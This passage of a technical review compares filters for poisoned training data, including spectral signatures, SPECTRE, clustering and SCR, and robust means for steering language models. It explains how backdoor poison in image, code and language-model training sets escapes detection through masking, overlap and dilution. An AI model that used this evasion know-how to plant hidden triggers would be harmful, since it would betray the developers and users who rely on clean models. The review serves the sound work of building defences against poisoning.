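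| Gaussian, variances from 25 down to 0.1 | 2 | slightly worse than the clean mean | matches the clean mean |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 | better than the clean mean | better than the clean mean, but erratic |
| Laplace | 1 | matches the clean mean | matches the clean mean |
| Poisson | 1 | matches the clean mean | matches the clean mean |
| Three Gaussian groups | 200 | gets worse as contamination rises | large errors at some settings |

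Both filters beat the clean mean on the Student t data because the plain mean estimates poorly when tails are heavy, even without contamination. In a sample of this size, the longest clean vector typically adds about 30 to the variance along its own direction, well above the alarm level of 6. The filter deletes such vectors, which improves the estimate because they pull the mean farthest.

The Laplace and Poisson runs provide little evidence about heavy tails, because the features are independent and the data are close to Gaussian along a direction that combines 500 of them. A single Laplace feature has an excess kurtosis of 3, but the excess kurtosis is 0.006 along a direction that weights all 500 equally.

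In the last row, a third of the clean points lie around the origin and a third lie on each side of it, 22 units away along one line. The contamination lies on the same line, 45 units out. The top direction runs through both the clean groups and the contamination, which makes this test easier than one where two clean groups mask contamination in a perpendicular direction. The eigenvalue filter and projected gradient descent still got worse as contamination rose, and Anderson and Phillips suggest that these methods may have deleted an entire clean group.

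LRV did best here and even beat the clean mean until contamination passed about 20%. This is because its final step takes the median along the line, and that median falls in the middle group as long as contamination stays below 25%. The centre of that group is the true mean.

### Tails, sample size or covariance

The eigenvalue filter did well on the Student t data, so heavy tails alone do not explain why it failed on real features. But the Student t data have only one kind of heavy tail, in which every direction has the same variance and a point is extreme in all directions at once. A long tail towards one related class, of the kind Avidan and colleagues measured, could have a different effect.

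Sample size does not explain the failure either. Anderson and Phillips repeated the cat and dog test at 10% contamination with up to 5,000 images. For ResNet-18 that is almost ten images per feature, and the eigenvalue filter still failed.

More data can make the problem worse when the covariance is wrong, because the corrected alarm level falls as the sample grows. With 512 features, it is about 18 for 100 images and 2.1 for 5,000. At 5,000 images, clean data can stay below it only if their effective rank is at least about 240. The ResNet-18 that Ndiour and colleagues measured had an effective rank of at most about 29 in its last layer, which would put the rescaled top eigenvalue at 18 or more. They trained their network on CIFAR-10. A pretrained network may have a flatter spectrum, but it would have to be much flatter to stay below the alarm level.

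The synthetic run with unequal variances fits this account, although the filter did fairly well there. The largest variance in that run was only twice the average, which gives an effective rank of about 250. For clean data of this kind, a standard formula for large random matrices predicts a top eigenvalue of about 4.9 with 500 points, below the alarm level of 6.0, and about 2.5 with 5,000 points, above the alarm level of 2.1. Anderson and Phillips do report that the eigenvalue filter's error did not converge to that of the clean mean as the sample grew, and they attribute this to the rescaling.

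A wrong variance also breaks the step that decides which points to delete. If the variance along the top direction is 18, 64% of a perfectly Gaussian class lies more than 2 units from the median, while the filter assumes less than 5%. Anderson and Phillips replaced this Gaussian cut-off with a rule that deletes a fixed fraction of the points in each round, as entropy scoring does. This removed the failure on clean data with MiniLM and BERT, but the filter was still worse than the plain mean on contaminated data.

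The remaining problem must therefore lie in the scores, which flag clean points when the top direction reflects ordinary variation among them. If 40 of 400 points are contaminated and the filter deletes 100 clean ones, the contaminated share rises from 10% to 13.3%, and the contamination shifts the mean a third farther than it would without filtering.

These comparisons suggest that the unknown covariance is the main cause, but no run isolates it. The decisive test would be to whiten the features with the true covariance of the clean points, which the experimenter knows, and then run the eigenvalue filter. If the filter worked, the cause would be the unknown covariance, and otherwise it would be tails or clusters. The ResNet-18 data are large enough for this test, but Anderson and Phillips left covariance estimation to future work. They tried a robust estimate of the average variance, but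 it was often too low on difficult contamination, which made the filters keep deleting clean points.

The success of entropy scoring is harder to explain. If the top eigenvalue were 18 and the second 13% lower, as Tran and colleagues measured for birds, α = 4 would give the top direction about 10,000 times the weight of the next. The two scores would then be almost the same, yet their results were very different. The leading variances in these features may have been closer together, or the code may scale the covariance before taking the exponential.

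### A follow-up on newer language models

MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT are small models from before 2021. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer et al., 2026) tested four robust estimators on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B: entropy scoring, median of means, Lee–Valiant and feature-by-feature pruning of extreme values. It did not test the eigenvalue filter. Anderson and Phillips are among its authors, so it is not an independent replication.

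Steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its features as it generates text. This vector is the mean of the features for answers that show a behaviour, such as seeking power, minus the mean for answers that do not. Anderson and colleagues corrupted part of the 800 pairs of answers used for each behaviour and tested whether a robust mean could correct the resulting vector.

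The earlier ranking did not hold. Entropy scoring often found no outliers at all, and most of the alternatives, median of means among them, did about as badly as the plain mean. The Lee–Valiant estimator was the most reliable:

- With random text as contamination, it matched the clean result up to 30%.
- With swapped labels, it nearly matched the clean result below 40%.
- With examples of an opposite behaviour, it removed most of the effect.
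- With examples of a similar behaviour, it was inconsistent. When power-seeking examples contaminated a wealth-seeking dataset, it mistook clean points for outliers and moved the vector towards power-seeking.

The authors attribute the failure of entropy scoring to clean data that are not Gaussian, made worse by having more features than examples. With 800 examples and 4,096 features, a typical size they mention, the corrected alarm level is about 13. If the clean variance were 1 in every direction, a group with 10% of the data would have to be more than about 8 standard deviations away to set off the alarm. Such a high level could keep the alarm from going off, but with "field" it kept going off even after the filter had deleted more than 2τ of the points. If the code rescaled the data as before, clean features with an effective rank below about 310 would have triggered it. Either these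 features spread their variance over far more directions than those of the image networks do, or the rescaling differed.

Anderson and colleagues also tried a larger dataset with 8,068 training examples. Results varied less between runs, but contamination still did damage, and Lee–Valiant still repaired only part of it. They conclude that small samples are not the only problem. With 4,096 features, however, this dataset has only about two examples per feature, so it is a weaker test of sample size than the 5,000 cat and dog images.

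### Error in the mean and poison left behind

All of this contamination was natural data from another category. No attacker chose the points to evade a filter, and no network was trained on them. Poison in the training data could be easier or harder to find than dogs among cats, because it would help shape the network's features.

The measure of success also differs from what a defender needs. In the "field" test, the target was the mean of all 400 farmland sentences, and the clean points came from the same 400, so their plain mean is close to the target by construction. An estimator that discards unusual but legitimate sentences is scored as wrong, even if it would predict new sentences equally well.

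A few surviving outliers also barely change the error in the mean. In the synthetic Gaussian test, 50 of the 500 points were outliers, about 22 units from the clean mean. If a filter removed 45 of them and no clean points, the remaining five would raise the error from about 1.05 to 1.08, an increase no larger than the variation between runs. In a CIFAR-10 label with 500 poisoned images, removing the same fraction of outliers would leave 50 poisoned images in the training set.

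## Poison filters run on poisoned training sets

Researchers test poison filters by counting the poisoned images that remain in the training set instead of measuring the error in the mean. Many also retrain a network on the filtered data to see whether the trigger still works.

A filter can miss poison because of masking or overlap. In masking, the clean data do not have the shape that the filter assumes, so clean images get the highest scores and the filter removes them instead of the poison. The stretched clouds and the distant subclass both masked the poison, and the filter would have found it with a better description of the clean data. In overlap, the poison has almost the same features as the clean images, so no assumption about the clean data would help. Some attackers design their poison to overlap with clean data.

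### Telling masking from overlap

Masking and overlap both leave most of the poison in place, so counting the poisoned images left does not distinguish them. Comparing the number caught with the number random removal would catch helps. If a label has 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones, removing 375 at random catches about 18 poisoned images. If the poison overlaps completely with the clean data, any filter should catch about that many.

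Hayase and colleagues ran the spectral signatures filter on 250 poisoned images that carried three different pixel marks, and it caught none. If the filter had removed images at random, the chance of missing all 250 would have been about 1 in 100 million. The poisoned images must therefore have lain closer to the centre than the clean images did along the direction the filter checked. Their own filter, SPECTRE, caught 241 of the 250.

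| Measurement | Masking | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images caught, compared with random removal | can be far fewer | about as many |
| Clean images removed | mainly one subclass, or the extremes of one direction | close to a random sample |
| Scores in labels without poison | more extreme than the filter's assumption allows | about what the assumption predicts |
| Scores after whitening with the true clean covariance | poison scores highest | poison still scores like clean data |

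Only an experimenter who planted the poison can make the last comparison. Hayase and colleagues did so for a three-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images. The top eight directions in the original features did not separate poisoned from clean images, but the top direction did after whitening with the true clean covariance. Whitening with a robust estimate of that covariance also separated them, so the failure in the original features was due to masking.

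### Spectral signatures in 2018

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on 18 attacks against CIFAR-10 labels. They ran each attack with 250 and with 500 poisoned images, which they call 5% and 10%.

| | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that left no poisoned images after filtering | 9 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Most poisoned images left by any attack | 57 of 250 | 7 of 500 |
| Poisoned images left in all 18 attacks | 116 of 4,500 | 19 of 9,000 |

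At 5% poisoning, the filter missed more poisoned images when the backdoor was weak. In 12 of the attacks, the trigger worked on at least 95% of test images before filtering, and the filter left at most one poisoned image. In the other six, the trigger worked on 74 to 90% of test images, and the filter left 1 to 57 poisoned images. A network that has only partly learned a trigger may give the marked images less distinctive features, which would be a mild form of overlap. The missed images did little harm, since after retraining the trigger's success rate was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than on a network trained on clean data.

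Tran and colleagues report results for the layer where the filter removed the most poison on average. This favoured the filter, because a defender who does not know which images are poisoned cannot choose a layer that way.

Hayase and colleagues ran the same filter on a similar network, using trucks labelled "deer" as the poison. When the trucks were marked with a single pixel, the filter caught 471 of 500, but it caught only 103 when 250 were used and none when 125 were used. When a faint periodic pattern replaced the pixel, it caught only 19 of 500, even though the trigger worked on 97.5% of test images.

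### Clean images lost to a fixed quota

The filter of Tran and colleagues also deletes clean images, which the counts of remaining poisoned images do not show. At 5% poisoning, it removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, 3,750 in total. Nine labels contain no poison, so 3,375 of these images are clean. In the poisoned label, the filter removes another 125 clean images if it catches all the poison, and 182 in the weakest case. In total, it deletes at least 3,500 clean images, which is 7% of the training set and at least 14 for every poisoned image removed.

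The loss of clean images does not show up in test accuracy either. At 10%, the filter removes at least 7,000 of them, but the retrained networks averaged 92.7% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on the full clean set.

Because of the quota, the filter also cannot identify a data set as clean. If the defender assumes 250 poisoned images and the data contain none, the filter still removes 3,750 images, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. If the data contain 50 poisoned images, the filter deletes at least 74 clean images for each poisoned one.

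Filtering only the label under attack saves most of these images. To find that label, Hayase and colleagues run SPECTRE on every label, whiten each label's features with the covariance of the images SPECTRE keeps, and choose the label with the highest average entropy score. This picked the right label for every attack whose trigger worked on more than a third of test images. When the training set contained 250 poisoned images marked by one pixel, SPECTRE then removed 375 images, 249 poisoned and 126 clean.

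The selection step assumes that the attacker targets one label. It always picks a label, so it would remove 375 images from a clean data set too.

Even a little poison that gets past a filter does more harm when training continues for a long time. Wang and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits from many clients, 3% of them malicious. Every earlier defence they tested slowed the backdoor, and SPECTRE delayed it the longest, but after enough of the 12,000 rounds the trigger worked almost every time. A filter that catches 99% of the poison in every round can still fail if the rest keeps arriving, an effect Wang and colleagues call backdoor leakage.

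### Whitening as a test of the covariance assumption

A filter that scores unwhitened features works best if clean features vary equally in every direction. Hayase and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters by running three versions of SPECTRE on 18 attacks. All three use the same projection onto the leading directions and the same entropy score. The first doesn't whiten, the second whitens with the ordinary covariance of all images, including the poisoned ones, and the third with a robust estimate of the clean covariance. The table adds up their counts for each type of attack.

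| Attack | Poisoned images | Caught without whitening | Caught with ordinary covariance | Caught with robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked pixels | 1,750 | 43% | 70% | 99% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 1,750 | 28% | 64% | 99% |
| Correct labels, slightly perturbed images | 875 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, images altered by a generative network | 875 | 94% | 99% | 100% |

The unwhitened version did worst when few images were poisoned. With one marked pixel, it caught 471 of 500 poisoned images, 131 of 250 and none of 125. The robust version caught 500, 249 and 124. Masking would produce this pattern, because fewer poisoned images add less variance while the clean variance stays the same.

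Whitening with the ordinary covariance worked better than the earlier example with 512 features would suggest. With this whitening, the entropy score is roughly the length of the whitened vector. The poison's mean can still add only about 20 to the squared length, but the squared lengths of clean Gaussian vectors have a standard deviation of about 6 with 20 features, compared with 32 with 512 features. Projecting onto a few directions first therefore makes the length a useful score.

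The experiment shows that unequal variances can hide poison and that a robust covariance estimate can reveal it, but not that the features are Gaussian. The theorem behind the robust estimate assumes Gaussian data and far more images per label than CIFAR-10 has, so it can't explain why the filter worked.

The number of directions that SPECTRE keeps provides some evidence about the tails. For correctly labelled images altered by a generative network, with 500 poisoned images, it worked only if it kept at most 55 directions. For an attack with two marked pixels and 31 poisoned images, it needed at least 85. Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures with many directions to heavy tails. They tried four ways of choosing the number:

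| Directions kept | Average share of poison caught | Share caught in the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for every attack | 76.5% | 0% |
| 100 for every attack | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Chosen automatically | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best number for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The automatic choice does not require knowing which images are poisoned, so a defender can avoid most of the damage from heavy tails without measuring the tails.

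How well a filter works also depends on how the poison is distributed. The theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes that the poison varies less than the clean data in every direction. Hayase and colleagues found that 500 images marked by one pixel varied more than the clean data in many directions, even after robust whitening. The top direction was then 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned means. Scoring images along that direction left 118 poisoned images in the training set, while scoring by whitened length left 3 and the entropy score left none. With 62 poisoned images split among three marks, whitened length left 22 and each of the other two scores left 5.

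### The same filter on other labels and data sets

Hayase and colleagues repeated their pixel attacks on nine other pairs of labels, such as airplanes labelled "truck", and compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and with clustering. They helped the clustering filter by specifying which cluster contained more poison. The table sums their counts over the nine pairs.

| Attack | Random removal | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
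|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisoned images | 14% | 76% | 54% | 99.6% |
| One pixel, 125 poisoned images | 4% | 11% | 10% | 98% |
| Three pixels, 500 poisoned images | 14% | 7% | 22% | 85% |
| Three pixels, 125 poisoned images | 4% | 0.6% | 3% | 48% |

With a one-pixel mark and 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures caught between 195 and 491 of them, depending on the pair of labels. SPECTRE, which whitens the features, caught at least 493 for every pair. The network, the mark and the amount of poison were the same throughout, so the differences between pairs must come from the labels or from chance in training. Whitening nearly eliminated these differences, which suggests that spectral signatures failed where a label's clean images varied more among themselves than they differed from the poisoned ones.

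How well a filter works depends on the direction and distance of the poison as well as the variance of the clean features. Spectral signatures caught 471 of 500 poisoned images in the "deer" label when the trigger was a pixel and 19 when it was a periodic pattern. The clean deer images were the same in both cases, although training on different poison may have changed their features.

The three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images is harder to interpret. SPECTRE caught at least 108 of them in four label pairs and at most 47 in the other five. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network merges the features of poisoned and clean images before the layer they inspected. A poor covariance estimate or a bad choice of directions could also explain the low counts. Whitening these features with the true clean covariance would show which explanation is right.

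The strength of the backdoor after retraining is a noisier measure than the number of poisoned images caught. With deer labelled "automobile", three pixels and 125 poisoned images, the trigger worked on 54% of test images before filtering. It worked on 66% after filtering with spectral signatures, which caught none of the poisoned images, and on 82% after clustering, which caught 4. Hayase and colleagues trained one network for each case, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

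A filter can also remove the backdoor while missing most of the poison. When airplanes were labelled "truck", SPECTRE left 78 of 125 poisoned images, and the trigger then worked on 2.5% of test images. With 500 poisoned images in the same label, SPECTRE left 126, and the trigger worked on 58%.

Results also differ between data sets. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that SPECTRE worked on SVHN but reached at most 50% accuracy on STL10, another set of photographs. Their attack targets training sets that have been condensed into a few synthetic images, sometimes ten per label. Ten images are too few to estimate a covariance in dozens of directions, so the failure may reflect sample size rather than the shape of the features.

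### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, ran both 2018 filters on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays with two labels. Each poisoned image carried a small bright square. Tamang poisoned 0, 1, 5 or 10% of the whole training set and trained five networks at each rate.

The spectral results use the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Before pooling the labels, Tamang replaces each score with its rank within its own label. This limits the AUROC even for a filter that scores every poisoned image above every clean image in its label. If the poison makes up a fraction c of its label, the poisoned images hold ranks from 1 − c to 1, but the clean images of every other label hold ranks from 0 to 1. A poisoned image therefore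 outranks, on average, only a fraction 1 − c/2 of the clean images in other labels. The table compares the best possible AUROC, calculated from the label sizes, with the measured one.

| Data and poison rate | Poison's share of its label | Best possible AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16% | 0.941 | 0.940 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28% | 0.900 | 0.894 |
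| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.851 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.778 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the filter ranked the poison almost perfectly within its label at every poisoning rate. The AUROC fell only because clean images held the top ranks in the unpoisoned label, a flaw the fixed quota shares. Clustering flagged no clean X-rays, so adding its flags to the score raised the AUROC to at least 0.996.

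On CIFAR-10, the measured values imply an AUROC within the poisoned label of about 0.97 at 1% poisoning, 0.94 at 5% and 0.58 at 10%. Tamang does not explain the drop at 10%, but the way the score is calculated is a likely cause. At that rate, the label contains 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images, so the overall mean lies halfway between the two groups. The squared distance from that mean therefore cannot distinguish them, even if they are far apart. Better assumptions about the clean data's tails or covariance would not help, because the score only works if the poison is a minority. The separation lemma excludes this case by requiring ε to be below one half.

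Clustering also failed at a 10% poisoning rate. Tamang's version flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the label's examples. That rule prevents many false alarms, but it also makes clustering miss poison that makes up half of a label. On CIFAR-10, clustering caught 92% of the poison at a 1% poisoning rate and 96% at 5%.

In the runs without poison, clustering flagged no X-rays in any of the five networks and no CIFAR-10 images in three of them. In the other two, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. Tamang reports these as false positive rates of 3.46% and 3.00% and does not explain them. A CIFAR-10 label has 5,000 images, so the two counts equal 34.6% and 30.0% of one label, both under the 35% limit. Clustering probably split a single clean label unevenly in each of these two networks. If so, an overall rate of about 3% means the filter would delete about a third of one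 label.

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a new filter with eight others, including SPECTRE, on twelve attacks and three image data sets. They make the same distinction between masking and overlap, warning that class-level statistics may flag harmless variation and miss poison that blends into its class. Their filter needs 30 verified clean images per label.

1. For each image, it finds the weighted average of the verified feature vectors with the same label that comes closest to the image's own vector.
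2. It subtracts this average and keeps the remainder.
3. For each label, it fits two Gaussian groups to the remainders, one centred at zero and one shifted.
4. It inspects a label further only if its shift is much larger than that of a typical label.
5. In those labels, it removes images that lie further along the shift than nearly all the verified ones.

On each data set, the filter caught more than 99.5% of the poison on average and removed less than 2% of the clean images. After retraining, the triggers worked less than 1% of the time on average, and accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what perfect removal would give. Yang, Huang and colleagues developed the winning filter, so the comparison is not independent. They also kept only attacks whose trigger worked more than 80% of the time.

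The filter still assumes that its two groups have variance 1 in every direction, and step 5 assumes that clean remainders are Gaussian along the shift. With 30 verified images, the cut-off lies about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean. Heavy tails matter little at that distance, since a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has about 1.1% of its points beyond it, compared with 0.6% for a Gaussian.

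Subclasses are a greater risk. The chance that 30 randomly chosen images include none from a subclass that makes up 5% of the label is about 21%, and for a 1% subclass it is 74%. The average in step 1 would then match the subclass's images poorly, and they could share a shift as poisoned images do. Yang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless variation can cause shared shifts. They rely on step 4 to distinguish these from poison, which works only if the harmless shifts are about equally strong in most labels.

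The comparison makes it hard to judge how well SPECTRE works on real features. Yang, Huang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the poisoned label and the number of poisoned images, which helps it. But the poisoning rates may hurt it, because they are fractions of the whole training set, typically 1% or 5%. A CIFAR-100 label has 500 images, so moving 1% of the training set into one label would add as many poisoned images as there are clean ones. A filter that treats the minority as poison cannot work there, whatever the shape of the clean features. Verified images solve this problem by showing which group is clean.

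The quota also affects how many clean images SPECTRE removes. If it catches all the poison and removes 1.5 times as many images as there are poisoned ones, it removes about 0.5% of the clean images at a poisoning rate of 1% and about 2.6% at 5%. These figures follow from the quota and the poisoning rate, so they would be the same however the features are distributed.

There is less evidence for language models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies the spectral signatures filter on source-code models. Every attack it tested worked on 100% of marked inputs, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. In a task with two equally common labels, that poison would make up about 2% of the examples with its label, and the separation lemma would require a distance of about 17 standard deviations.

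A model that predicts the next word is trained without class labels, so the defender must first decide how to group documents for comparison. If about 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model trained on a corpus of any size, they can be a tiny fraction of each group. In a group of a million documents, 250 poisoned ones that lie 10 standard deviations from the clean mean along one direction add 0.025 to the clean variance of 1 there. Spectral signatures would miss them if clean documents varied even 3% more in some other direction.

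### Feature shape and removal on the same features

None of these studies measured both the tails or subclasses of clean features and how much poison a filter caught in the same features. Müller and Hein, Shin and Kim, and Avidan and colleagues measured tails but ran no poison filters. Tran and colleagues published the variances of clean images for two of their attacks, along with the number of poisoned images left after filtering.

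Hayase and colleagues came closest to testing the assumptions directly. For two attacks, they plotted the variances of clean and poisoned features after whitening, and they ran an ablation that changed only the filter's covariance assumption. They inferred heavy tails from the failures with many directions, but a direct measurement could confirm or refute this.

An experimenter could start with the nine pairs of labels. For each pair, they could whiten the features with the true clean covariance, measure the distance between the clean and poisoned means, and compute the excess kurtosis of the clean images in the directions that SPECTRE keeps. If the distance were small in the five pairs where SPECTRE caught at most 47 of 125 poisoned images, overlap would explain the failures. If the distance were large and the kurtosis high, heavy tails would more likely have spoiled the covariance estimate.
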